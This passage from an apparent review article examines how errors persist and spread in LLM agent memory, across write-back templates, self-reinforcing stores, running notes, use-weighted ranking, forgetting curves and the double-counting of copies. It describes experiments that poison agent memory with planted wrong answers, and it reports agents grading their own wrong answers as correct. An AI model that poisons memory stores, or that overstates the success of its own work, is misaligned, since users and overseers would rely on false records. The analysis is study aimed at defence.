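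Each write-back followed a template, with the full question, the old answer, and usually a remark that it "repeats the historical answer for future use". Almost any similarity search would rank seven such entries above the filler. In the printed cases they took all five places, so the density was the average similarity between the copies and the original. The rise from 0.39 to 0.93 therefore follows largely from what the experimenters put into the store, and we can learn little from it about how A-MEM differs from LangMem.

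The same is true of the flat line over 30 searches. Nobody added, removed or edited an entry during that time, so there was little reason for the results to change. The test does show that old entries in these frameworks don't recede by themselves while the memory is unchanged. It doesn't show what would happen over a month of ordinary use, with new entries arriving every day. Reading entries also wouldn't be harmless in a system that favors frequently used ones, which the next section covers.

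The density after the correction is also somewhat too high, because Li and colleagues counted warnings about the old answer as part of the old family. Some memories contained an entry stating that the old answer "is superseded and must not control the current answer". In one case, this warning ranked first, directly above the correction, and the reader answered correctly.

The loss of accuracy is stronger evidence, because the template did not force the reader to accept what it read. Many of the wrong answers were absurd. Asked for a user's former last name, DeepSeek answered "20", since all five retrieved entries gave that number. It did reject the entries when it could use general knowledge. Asked whether two bands were both from the United States, it correctly answered yes, although five entries gave the answer as "MiMA". A believable error like "dollars" would probably be harder to reject,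 but an agent's natural notes would vary more than the template and might leave more room for a correction.

Li and colleagues also planted every error, and they did not estimate how often errors would arise in ordinary use. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) gives a rough idea, based on 400 unedited entries that two memory-writing programs produced from long conversations. Between 17% and 21% of the entries lacked support in the conversation, even after a search for evidence beyond the passages the program had cited. One common fault is to join two true facts with an invented link. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence for the move, the job, and the causal link between them.

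An unsupported entry isn't necessarily false, and language models did most of the labelling. Still, if even a fraction of these entries are wrong, an agent that writes many of them each day will soon store its first error. Checking entries before storing them was of limited help, because the models Liu and Zhao used as checkers let through 59% to 89% of the unsupported ones.

### When the model writes its own copies

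In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the loop without templated copies. Their agent answered the same question about an invented company 150 times, and the software stored every answer. The memory started with ten entries, nine of which gave a figure with one wrong digit. Before each answer, the software picked eight entries at random for the model to read.

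In 15 runs, three with each of five fairly small models, the memory ended up either mostly true or mostly false. In eight runs, at most 31% of the final entries were false. In the other seven, more than half were false, and in six of those, more than 93% were. The near-even split was partly luck, because in a larger set of 220 runs, 173 ended mostly false and only 39 mostly true. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model from 2025, ended with a mostly false memory in all 20 runs.

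Some arithmetic helps to explain the split. Let f be the share of false entries among n entries, and let p be the chance that the next answer is false. After the agent stores that answer, the expected share is (nf + p)/(n + 1), so the expected change is

(p − f) / (n + 1)

An error's share of the memory grows when the model repeats it at a rate above that share, and shrinks when the rate is below it. In these runs, p rose with the number of false entries the model had just read, so a few unlucky draws at the start produced more false entries, which made later draws worse. When Chen and colleagues replaced the model with a coin that gave the false answer 30% of the time regardless of the memory, 113 of 300 runs ended in the gap left by the models' runs.

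The formula also shows why an early correction has more effect. Adding one true entry to ten others reduces the false share by an eleventh, but adding one to 150 reduces it by less than 1%. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing a fixed number of the agent's answers with true statements. Runs ended mostly false 20% of the time when the true statements came first, 33% when they were spread evenly, 40% when they came last, and 47% when no answers were replaced.

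How far this applies to a real agent depends on how the agent searches its memory. When Chen and colleagues replaced the random draw with a ranking by embedding similarity, the share of runs that ended mostly false fell by 50 percentage points if only one of the ten starting entries was false, but rose by about 7 points if nine were. Similarity search may therefore protect a memory that is mostly correct, but it did not help when most entries were already false.

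Models are also more likely to repeat a false entry when they don't know the fact well from training. In tests with real facts from Wikidata, where every retrieved entry was false, models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. An agent's memory mostly holds facts of the first kind, such as how Halden Paper invoices this firm, which no model learned in training.

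### Errors carried forward in running notes

An error can persist without multiplying into separate entries. Many agents keep one page of notes and rewrite it after every step:

new notes = f(task, old notes, last action, latest observation)

When an agent rewrites its notes, the old notes are part of the input, so the agent can copy a mistake into each new version even though the store never holds more than one copy at a time.

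*KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) traces this in an agent playing a text-based science game. The agent's notes placed it in the bathroom and said a metal pot held an unknown substance. The game reported that the agent was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. The rewritten notes corrected the location but still said the pot held an unknown substance.

The notes about the pot stayed wrong through several more rewrites, although the game repeatedly reported that it was empty. The description then became vague and finally disappeared, and the notes never recorded that the pot was empty. The location was corrected, but it was wrong again in a later version of the notes.

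Choi and colleagues chose this episode after the fact from an agent running on a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, so it doesn't indicate how often such errors occur. But it does show how an agent rewriting its notes can accept one correction and miss another in the same observation. Part of the difficulty is that notes are supposed to preserve information the agent can no longer see, such as whether it has completed a necessary step. A model that dropped every unconfirmed statement would lose that information too.

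*MemDoctor* (2026) reports a larger test in which experimenters altered values in an agent's memory during a conversation. By the end, 80% of the altered values were still there, and 97% of the wrong answers quoted the altered entry. When the model wasn't told that its answer was wrong, it detected no problem in two thirds of these cases. When it was told, it mostly attributed the error to the way it had answered, because the stored entry appeared to support the answer.

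Telling an agent that it has saved a false claim may do little to prevent later failures. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), users made false claims that an agent could save and rely on in later chats. When users took the claim back in conversation, the later failure rate fell only from 36.3% to 33.6% for the agent program Hermes-Agent and from 37.9% to 35.1% for another, OpenClaw. Asking the agent to edit its stored notes lowered the rates to 30.3% and 31.6%. Since many failures remained, the saved claims were probably not the only cause. One firm instruction beforehand not to save the claim worked as well as two rounds of editing afterwards.

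Rewriting can also introduce errors into notes that were right. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. The model then wrote general lessons from the correct solutions and revised those lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of them. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19. Both cases used the same solutions, so the repeated revision must have caused the drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that early mistakes in the lessons shaped the later versions.

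Newer models show the same pattern in a milder form. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of a set of test puzzles without memory. With notes it managed itself, it peaked at 80% and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from a peak of 58% to 48%, still above its 40% without memory.

### Errors that return through the log

A plain log of events avoids losing information through rewriting, but it also records what the agent did because of an error. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that when an agent retrieved records of past tasks as examples, mistakes in those records spread to similar tasks.

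Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a longer route, which they call error reproduction. Suppose the purchasing assistant has a rule to convert Halden's invoices from dollars before approving them. It follows the rule in February and March, and its log records each conversion. In April the bookkeeper deletes the rule. In May the assistant reviews its log for useful habits, finds that it has always converted Halden's invoices, and writes the rule again. The new rule is not a copy of the deleted one, so a search for copies before the review would have found nothing to remove. (A later section deals with conclusions that an agent draws from an error and stores directly.)

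Wang and colleagues compared agents that kept only their logs with agents that also kept rules they had drawn from those logs. Across three models and three kinds of task, the agents with both did worse in seven of nine combinations, though some of the differences were small. With Llama 4 Scout, the success rate in a simulated online shop fell from 45% to 35%. Reproduced errors may not have been the cause, since stored rules can also mislead an agent by not fitting the next task. But Wang and colleagues did find associations between earlier and later rules, which they describe as consistent with error reproduction.

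Wang and colleagues' own design keeps the log, writes fresh guidance for each task, and discards that guidance afterwards. This stops an agent from reusing a faulty rule directly. But the log still contains whatever the agent did while following the guidance, and they acknowledge that an error can return through it.

An agent can go on misreading its own record over many attempts. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined logs from agents that wrote themselves a note after each failed attempt at a household task in a text game. In 16 tasks where the notes had become repetitive, none of the 121 notes named the right object. One agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its notes discussed a tomato and a microwave, although the game restated the correct task before every attempt.

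The agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the slightly newer GPT-4o mini did not confuse the objects in this way. When Dixit and colleagues erased the memory before each attempt, the agent still failed 14 of the 16 tasks, so the notes were not the main reason for most of the failures. The agent solved the other two tasks on the first attempt, but with its notes it had needed seven and eight attempts.

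## What happens when a system favours memories that are used often?

An old error can outrank its correction even if the agent never stores another copy of the error. Many memory systems rank entries partly by how recently or how often the agent has used them, and an error that has been in memory for months has a record of use that a new correction lacks.

Suppose the purchasing assistant saves no notes of its answers, so its memory holds only the dollar entry from January and the euro entry from April. When the bookkeeper's correction enters memory, the assistant has already retrieved the January entry six times.

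### Scores that rise with use

An early model for such rankings was *Generative Agents*, a 2023 project by Park and colleagues in which language models played characters in a simulated town. According to Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, it scored memories by a fixed combination of three quantities, which one can write as

score = a × relevance + b × importance + c × recency

Relevance is similarity to the present situation. A language model rates importance once, when the agent stores the memory. Recency falls with the time since the agent last accessed the memory. The bonus that Murshed tested in StaleBench instead shrank with an entry's age, which helped the newer version. When recency is measured from the last access, the euro entry loses its lead as soon as a search returns only the dollar entry.

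Other rules count uses. A simple one adds a logarithm to the similarity:

score = similarity + β × ln(1 + n)

Here n is the number of times the agent has retrieved the entry, and β sets the weight of the count. The logarithm makes the first few uses matter most. If both entries have a similarity of 0.89 and β is 0.02, six uses of the dollar entry add 0.02 × ln 7, or about 0.04, which raises its score to 0.93. The euro entry still scores 0.89.

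The effect of the next search depends on how many entries it returns. If it returns only one, the dollar entry gets its seventh use and the gap in score widens. If it returns both, both counts rise and the gap narrows. After ten searches that return both, the counts are 16 and 10, and the difference in score has shrunk from 0.04 to less than 0.01. A correction can therefore catch up if it already reaches the reader, but falls further behind if it never does.

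MEMOIR, the memory system that Anand and colleagues built, instead raises an entry's importance when the entry seems to have contributed to an answer. By default it judges this by shared words:

τ = distinct words shared by entry and answer / distinct words in the entry

new importance = min(1, old importance + 0.3 × τ / (rank + 1))

Suppose the dollar entry starts with an importance of 0 and ranks first each time. The assistant answers "Halden Paper invoices in dollars", which contains every word of the entry, so τ is 1 and the entry's importance rises by 0.3/2 = 0.15. After six such answers, its importance is 0.90. MEMOIR's ranking then multiplies the entry's similarity by about 1.9 and leaves an unused entry's similarity roughly unchanged.

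Shared words are also a poor guide to which entry was right. If the euro entry ranks second, four of its five words appear in the answer "Halden Paper invoices in dollars", so it gets credit for an answer it contradicts. MEMOIR tries to limit this by updating importance only when the model assigned a high probability to the words of its answer. But a model that copies "dollars" from an entry may well be confident, and Anand and colleagues acknowledge that confident errors can still reinforce the wrong entries.

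### Forgetting curves

Use can also decide which entries survive. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, borrowed a formula from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who studied how quickly people forget:

R = e^(−t/S)

In the formula, R is retention, t is the time since the agent last used the memory, and S is the memory's strength. S starts at 1, and each use adds 1 to S and resets t to 0. Zhong and colleagues wanted a companion chatbot to seem more natural by forgetting old things that rarely came up, and they describe the formula as a highly simplified model.

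Gupta and Hsu (2026), in *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices*, use the same formula in a talking toy for children. They measure t in days and delete any memory whose retention falls below a threshold.

With a threshold of 0.1, this rule would delete the bookkeeper's correction. In systems of this kind, the user's latest message serves as the search query, so her remark about Halden's currency can itself retrieve the January entry. Let that be the sixth use. On the day of the correction, t is 0 for both entries, but S is 7 for the error and 1 for the correction. If nobody asks about Halden for three days, their retention is:

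error: e^(−3/7) ≈ 0.65

correction: e^(−3) ≈ 0.05

The assistant deletes the correction and keeps the error. The bookkeeper even caused the error to be kept longer by mentioning it in the correction.

Under the formula, an entry's retention falls to 0.1 after S × ln 10 days without further use, or about 2.3 days for each unit of strength S.

| Uses so far | Strength | Retention after three days | Days until retention falls to 0.1 |
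|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.22 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.47 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.65 | 16.1 |
| 12 | 13 | 0.79 | 29.9 |

A question every two weeks is now enough to keep the dollar entry indefinitely, because each use makes it last longer. The euro entry expires unless its first question comes within 2.3 days. A threshold of 0.01 would double both periods, but the correction would still expire first.

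Gupta and Hsu did not simulate the passage of time in their tests, so their results don't show how much this rule helps or harms. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory V3.3*, did simulate it, for a memory system of his own design. Its strength formula is

S = 2 × ln(1 + accesses) + terms for importance, confirmations and emotional weight

with a fixed minimum. The system treats a fact as forgotten when R falls to 0.05. Over 30 simulated days, facts that the agent used daily reached an average strength of 11.28, and facts it used only once had 1.69.

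Time in this simulation runs in hours, so at those strengths a fact used once crosses the line after about five hours, and a fact used every day crosses it after about 34. An assistant that nobody uses at weekends would forget on Sunday what it had used every day until Friday. The simulation shows that the formula separates frequently used facts from unused ones, but Bhardwaj did not test whether the surviving facts were true. Facts from untrusted sources fade up to three times as fast, which could help with corrections.

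Deleting entries that seem to have little value is risky even when no correction is involved. Anand and colleagues tried two rules for doing this and had a separate, fairly small model audit the deletions. The model judged that 84% of the deletions under one rule and 64% under the other had lost information. The team left both rules out of MEMOIR's core design.

### Why a well-established fact should resist some challenges

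A memory system that gave no weight to its history would have the opposite weakness of accepting changes too easily. Suppose a dozen invoices from Halden have arrived in euros, and then a temporary worker says that Halden "might want pounds now". An assistant that immediately changed the recorded currency would be wrong more often than one that waited for better evidence.

Ding and Wu (2026) argue in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* that a fact confirmed many times should withstand a weak or unreliable challenge but give way to strong, reliable evidence. They draw on research on human memory, in which well-learned associations are harder to overwrite than weakly learned ones. By their argument, a formal notice from Halden should change the entry, no matter how many euro invoices came before it.

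Their test suite, MEMPROBE, scores both halves of this requirement. Plasticity is a system's accuracy on questions where it should have accepted an update, and stability is its accuracy where it should have kept what it had. Ding and Wu combine them in a harmonic mean:

balance = 2 × plasticity × stability / (plasticity + stability)

A system that accepts every new statement might score 1 for plasticity and 0 for stability. The ordinary average of those scores is 0.5, but their harmonic mean is 0.

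Across 56 short episodes with several kinds of conflict, the overall accuracy of six memory systems ranged from 41.5% for Mem0 to 88.4% for A-MEM. A model that read each episode in full reached 88.8%. Most systems were better at giving the current value than at identifying where a value came from. This weakness is serious here because a system needs the source of a challenge to judge whether the challenge is strong.

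The argument supports counting confirmations rather than uses. Twelve invoices in euros are twelve observations of how Halden behaves, but twelve questions about its currency show only that people want to know it. Bhardwaj's formula has separate terms for accesses and confirmations, but accesses mattered most in his simulation.

### When failures lower an entry's score

An agent could instead record whether things went well when it used an entry. Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, proposes a score called Memory Worth:

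Memory Worth = successes / (successes + failures)

An entry that has never been used gets a score of 0.5. A ranking that includes this score could still favour old entries, but frequent use would also give a bad entry more chances to fail.

Simsek tested this in a simulation with 100 memories, each with a fixed usefulness between 0 and 1. For each task, the software retrieved eight memories, and their average usefulness, plus some noise, set the chance of success. When retrieval favored memories with high scores, the errors did not compound. Memories with undeservedly high scores were retrieved more often, and the resulting failures lowered their scores. After 10,000 tasks, the rank correlation between the scores and true usefulness was about 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. Random retrieval gave 0.89.

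In that simulation, no memory went from useful to harmful. Simsek also ran a scripted test in which one did. An entry about Czechoslovakia was right for the first 100 tasks and wrong afterwards, when the questions concerned the period after the country split up. The entry's score was about 0.97 just before the change. It fell below 0.40, Simsek's threshold for a low-value memory, only near task 300, and ended at 0.17 after 3,000 tasks. Software judged success by looking for keywords in the retrieved text, so no language model had to notice a mistake.

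The delay comes from the formula, under which an entry with h successes needs more than 1.5 × h failures to fall below 0.40. If the dollar entry had given six right answers before Halden changed currency, it would need ten wrong ones to fall below that threshold. After 100 right answers, it would need 151. Simsek mentions giving recent outcomes more weight, which would shorten the delay, but the proof that the score settles on the right value would no longer hold.

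A correction matches the same questions as the error, so the software may retrieve both together. This creates a further problem because Simsek's score divides credit among all the retrieved memories without working out which one caused the result. In another simulation, one memory had a usefulness of 0.90 and another 0.05, but both ended with a score of about 0.49 because the software always retrieved them together. The scores separated clearly only when the useful memory appeared without the other in about 30% of tasks. If the assistant keeps retrieving "dollars" and "euros" together, each entry will share the credit or blame for the other.

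### When the agent grades itself

Memory Worth also depends on someone or something noticing the failures. If a bank rejects a dollar payment to Halden, the assistant has evidence from outside its memory, but an assistant that grades its own answer may check "dollars" against the January entry and record a success.

Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, measured how often models approve their own wrong answers. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 41%, and GPT-5.4 mini 54%.

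They then followed the consequences in an agent that wrote database queries for 1,534 questions. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past attempts, with the grades it had given them. It then wrote a query, graded the result and stored the new attempt. The search ignored the grades, but the agent could rely more on attempts marked correct.

Let p be the share of trusted memories that are wrong. The agent's error rate e rises with p, and the share of wrong attempts among newly trusted ones is q:

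e = e₀ + κp

q = eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s)

Here e₀ is the error rate with a clean memory, κ is how strongly wrong memories raise it, ℓ is the share of wrong attempts that the agent approves, and s is the share of right attempts that it approves. Asadolahi and colleagues measured e₀ = 0.32, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.76 and s = 0.90.

Without feedback from memory, e stays at 0.32 and q is 0.243 / (0.243 + 0.612), or 0.28. With feedback, the first wrong memories cause more errors, the agent approves most of those errors, and p rises until it equals q at about 0.45. The observed share was 0.42, much closer to the prediction with feedback. The memory held about 50% more errors than lenient grading alone would explain.

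A second model may not be good enough at judging memories. When three GPT-5.4 models of different sizes regraded Haiku's factual memories, their unanimous verdicts were right only 21% of the time. Verdicts from a checker that looked up outside evidence had a correlation of 0.76 with the truth, compared with at most 0.29 for any single GPT-5.4 judge.

For the database agent, Asadolahi and colleagues used signs of failure that they could check without knowing the right answer. They lowered the grade if a query crashed, returned nothing, or contained a name that was not in the question and might have come from an old memory. This raised accuracy from 54.0% to 56.9%. The same agent without memory reached 52.4%, so even a memory with many wrong entries was slightly better than none.

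### Giving less-used entries a chance

MEMOIR counters the advantage of familiar entries with an exploration bonus:

bonus = 0.05 × √(ln(1 + t) / (1 + n))

Here t is the number of questions the system has handled and n is the number of times it has retrieved the entry. After 100 questions, an unused euro entry gets 0.11 and a dollar entry with six uses gets 0.04.

Anand and colleagues tested the design on 1,905 questions about long conversations and measured how much of the necessary evidence appeared in the top five entries. The starting figure was 58.8%. Raising importance after use added 0.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Adding the exploration bonus brought the gain to 1.1 points, and updating importance only after confident answers brought it to 1.5. On questions that combined several entries, the full method gained 7.2 points, so learning from past use has some value.

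The questions did not specifically test corrections, and the bonus would do little for a correction that competes with an often-credited error. The euro entry gains 0.07 on the dollar entry, but six credited answers have already raised the dollar entry's multiplier from about 1 to 1.9. The bonus could still lift the correction into the top five past other entries with closer scores, and the reader would then at least see both versions.

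Hu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents*, go further and penalise entries for past exposure. Their method, AMIE, multiplies an entry's similarity by

1 − λ × n / (n + κ)

In the simplest version, n is the number of times the original search has returned the entry. λ sets the maximum penalty, and κ is the value of n at which the penalty reaches half that maximum. With λ = 0.5 and κ = 6, six appearances reduce the dollar entry's score from 0.89 to 0.67, while a new euro entry stays at 0.89.

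This simple count raised accuracy in some tests and lowered it in others. On GroupMem, a test of memory for group conversations, it lowered accuracy for three of the five memory systems. Hu and colleagues also trained a small model to choose which retrieved entries to penalise, which raised accuracy in all 15 combinations of memory system and test, by 0.7 to 3.4 points. With the memory system MemoryOS on GroupMem, the count lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, while the trained model raised it by 2.6.

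The count can make results worse because it penalises an entry for being useful. Suppose the original search now returns the euro entry thirty times and leaves the dollar entry out. The euro entry's score falls to 0.52, but the dollar entry's score stays at 0.67 because its count is still six. If the dollar entry is still among the candidates, the penalty brings the error back.

### Why expiry dates miss the important moment

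A developer might instead give every entry an expiry date. This suits facts whose end is known in advance, such as "The office lease runs until June". It suits Halden's currency less well, because nobody at the firm knew in January that Halden would change it in April.

If every entry expires 90 days after the assistant writes it, and the currency changes at a random point in that period, the false entry remains for another 45 days on average. A 30-day limit cuts this to 15 days. But if Halden changes currency only once every two years, the 30-day limit forces the assistant to relearn a true fact roughly two dozen times for each change.

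Gradually lowering an entry's importance as it ages causes a similar problem. When Anand and colleagues did this, the search found 5.9 percentage points less of the evidence for questions that combined several entries, though only 0.3 points less across all questions. They say this happened because it suppressed facts that went unused for many sessions before they were needed, which is why MEMOIR never lowers an entry's importance because of its age.

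Renewing the date at each use would protect the facts people ask about most, but it would also protect them after they become false. The Czechoslovakia entry in Simsek's test had nearly its highest score when it became false. With a renewable 90-day limit, the dollar entry would never expire as long as someone asked about Halden's currency once a quarter and the search kept returning the old answer.

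## Do models treat repeated statements as independent evidence?

However a system ranks its entries, a search will sometimes return the correction together with several versions of the error. Suppose the purchasing assistant's reader receives four entries about Halden's currency, none showing a date. The January entry, which came from a misread price list, and two monthly summaries support dollars, while the bookkeeper's sentence supports euros. The reader has three statements against one, and how much the three should count depends on where they came from.

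### What repetition should count for

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives an answer. In terms of odds, it is

odds after reading = odds before × likelihood ratio of each report

A report's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if its claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a price list is in either dollars or euros, and anyone who reads it gets the currency right 80% of the time. A report of dollars then has a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the odds start even and three people read the list separately and all report dollars, the odds rise to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1 in favor of dollars.

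But the assistant copied the monthly summaries from the January entry, so they would contain "dollars" whether or not the entry was right. Each summary therefore has a ratio of 1, and the odds in favor of dollars are only 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 to 1. If the bookkeeper, who handles the invoices, is right 95% of the time, her sentence has a ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19 in favor of euros.

A reader might also not know whether the three statements are copies or independent. If it gives each possibility a 50% chance, the probability of seeing all three statements is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.8³ = 0.656 if Halden invoices in dollars, and ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2³ = 0.104 if it invoices in euros. Their joint likelihood ratio is about 6.3.

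| How the reader treats the three dollar entries | Odds, dollars to euros | Probability of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| As three independent reports | 64 to 19 | 77% |
| As copies or independent, with equal chances | 6.3 to 19 | 25% |
| As copies of one report | 4 to 19 | 17% |

Double counting therefore changes the answer from euros to dollars. The middle row is close to the bottom one because three independent sources would rarely all make the same mistake, whereas copies always repeat the original's mistake. A reader that doesn't know where its entries came from should give their agreement only a little weight.

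Reports can also be partly dependent, as when two colleagues read the same smudged invoice. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated exact values for reports that are each right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.7 if the correlation is 0.3, 1.3 if it is 0.6, and 1 if the reports are copies.

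### Repetition against a better source

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether repetition can outweigh credibility. They gave models two tables about an invented person, product or place. The tables differed in only one value, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. One table might name an invented government agency as its source, and the other an invented social media user. Schuster and colleagues measured how much these source names shifted the probability of each answer, and they presented every pair in both orders.

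With one table on each side, the 13 models generally favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. The next tests gave the social media value extra support against a single agency:

| Support for the social media value | Average shift in preference (points) |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate table | 33.9 |
| Two users, both named above one table | 6.2 |
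| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 |

Every model switched to the social media value when the table containing it appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user. When the table appeared only once but was shared by two users, the models kept favoring the agency's value. A reader counting sources would have done the reverse, giving weight to the second user but not to the second copy. Most of the models even preferred a repeated table with no named source to a single table with a named source.

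Schuster and colleagues then told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and ignore simple repetition when choosing. This weakened the effect but in most cases did not restore the original ranking. If the assistant's reader behaved the same way, labelling the correction "from the bookkeeper" would help when the error appeared only once, but might fail after the summaries had repeated it.

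These were open models from 2024 and early 2025 (Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Gemma 3), and they had to answer without reasoning first. In a separate test with one table supporting each value, they could also choose "Can't be answered". Most models still usually named one of the two values, although nothing in the tables showed which was right. An assistant that did this would name a currency when it should ask the bookkeeper.

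### Reworded copies against separate documents

A monthly summary rarely repeats an entry word for word. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) compared reworded copies with documents from different websites. It collected 1,635 yes-or-no questions on which web pages disagree, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Four models first answered without any documents. For a sample of 200 questions, they then received up to ten documents that contradicted their first answer, either separate web passages or paraphrases that another language model wrote of a single passage.

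| Model | Changed answer, separate documents | Changed answer, paraphrases | Average number needed, separate | Average number needed, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.3 | 2.0 |

All four models changed their answers more often in response to paraphrases than to separate documents, even though the paraphrases contained no new evidence after the first. However, separate documents changed answers faster. With only one or two documents, Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer more often if they were separate, and paraphrases became more effective only as their number grew. The averages in the last two columns cover only the questions on which the model changed its answer.

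The gap between the two conditions may not come from repetition alone. A single paraphrase repeats nothing, so if it persuaded the model less often than a single web passage, the texts themselves must have differed. The web passages also varied in quality. One printed example, offered as evidence that diamond mining does not help local economies, is a bibliography entry. We can't conclude that copies generally persuade a model more than real evidence does, but ten paraphrases of one passage should have been much less persuasive than ten separate documents, and they were not.

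In another of Naphade's experiments, the model started with one document on each side, which is closer to the purchasing assistant's situation. The model then changed its answer less often. For Llama 3.1 70B, further paraphrases soon stopped having much effect, while separate documents kept more of their effect. For the smaller models, paraphrases sometimes still had a stronger effect than separate documents. Showing the model even one copy of the correction may therefore limit the harm from repetition.

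Asking the models to reason step by step hardly changed the probabilities they gave, but the request came only after they had already answered once. Models that reason before answering might do better. Naphade also asked Llama 3.1 70B which document's removal would most affect its answer, then removed each document in turn to check. The model picked the right document for 26% of the questions, so asking a model which entry most affected its answer is a poor way to find a repeated error.

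### Telling the reader that the copies share a source

If models count copies as separate evidence because they don't recognise them as copies, a note identifying the copies should help. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested this with news reports, which newspapers often reprint from one agency. Four models judged whether 80 false claims were true. The claims were about invented people, so the models could not have learned about them in training. The table shows the share of false claims that each model accepted under nine conditions.

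| What the model received | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | at most 0.01 | at most 0.01 | at most 0.01 | at most 0.01 |
| One report | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Three identical copies | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Five identical copies | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Ten identical copies | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Three reports in different words | 0.34 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
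| Three copies among seven unrelated reports | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Three copies and a note that they are one source | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Ten copies and the same note | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted false claims far more often when given three copies of a report from different outlets than when given one report. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted most single reports, and the increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance. Some increase is reasonable when nothing indicates that the reports are copies, but Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted about as many false claims with the note identifying the copies as without it.

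Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but overcorrected. Three copies of a report should count as much as one. The model accepted 64% of the claims after one report, but none after three copies with the note. It also rejected true claims about invented people when given the note. Metales and colleagues conclude that the model treated the note as a warning and did not count sources. In an agent's memory, this could make the reader reject a correct fact because the agent had summarised it several times.

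A table listing each report's outlet and original wire story, with no instruction, had a similar effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted 1% of the claims. Acceptance fell to 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% for Llama 3.2 but stayed at 88% for phi4. Whether showing provenance beside each entry helps therefore depends on the model reading it.

The number of outlets also affected whether models accepted a claim. When the three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. An agent's memory might label one copy of a statement "chat", another "monthly summary" and a third "activity log". Metales and colleagues did not test such labels, but they could lead a model like Llama 3.2 to treat the copies as separate sources.

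The effect also appears when the model isn't forced to answer yes or no. Given the option, phi4 answered "Unsure" for 68% of the claims after one report, but it called 96% of the claims true after three copies of the report.

None of the nine conditions included a report that contradicted the claim, so the study doesn't show how these models would weigh copies against a correction. Metales and colleagues also tested only models from 2024 and 2025.

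### Is this the same as the illusory truth effect?

Schuster and colleagues, like Naphade, compare their results with the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a statement more believable if they have encountered it before. *CogBias* (2026) cites a review of 61 human studies that found a medium-sized effect. It also cites a common explanation, that repeated statements are easier to process and people mistake this ease for truth.

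The comparison describes the pattern but does little to explain it in language models. If ease of processing were the cause, the same text should be equally persuasive whoever published it, but Llama 3.2 accepted 71% of the claims when they came from three outlets and none when they came from one. Ten copies should also persuade at least as well as three, but they persuaded Llama 3.2 and phi4 less often. The longer input can't explain the drop in phi4, because three copies among seven unrelated reports still persuaded it 93% of the time. Identical copies should be easier to process than rewordings, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted more claims when the wording varied.

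Some of these models may have treated identical text as suspicious. When the three copies were attributed to Reuters, AP and BBC News, acceptance fell to 55% for phi4 and 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because rival organisations seldom publish exactly the same words. An explanation based on ease of processing leaves out this kind of judgment about where text comes from.

According to *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), only Griffin and colleagues had tested the effect directly in models before, in 2023, and it is unclear whether their result holds for newer models. Naphade did not examine the models' internal workings, so that study can't show whether they have anything like the human mechanism.

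### Recognising a shared source without acting on it

Even a model that can tell when two documents have the same origin may count them as two pieces of evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) found this with medical papers in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*. One clinical trial often leads to several publications. The STRIVE trial of the migraine drug erenumab, for example, produced a main report and a later analysis, while ARISE was a separate trial of the same drug.

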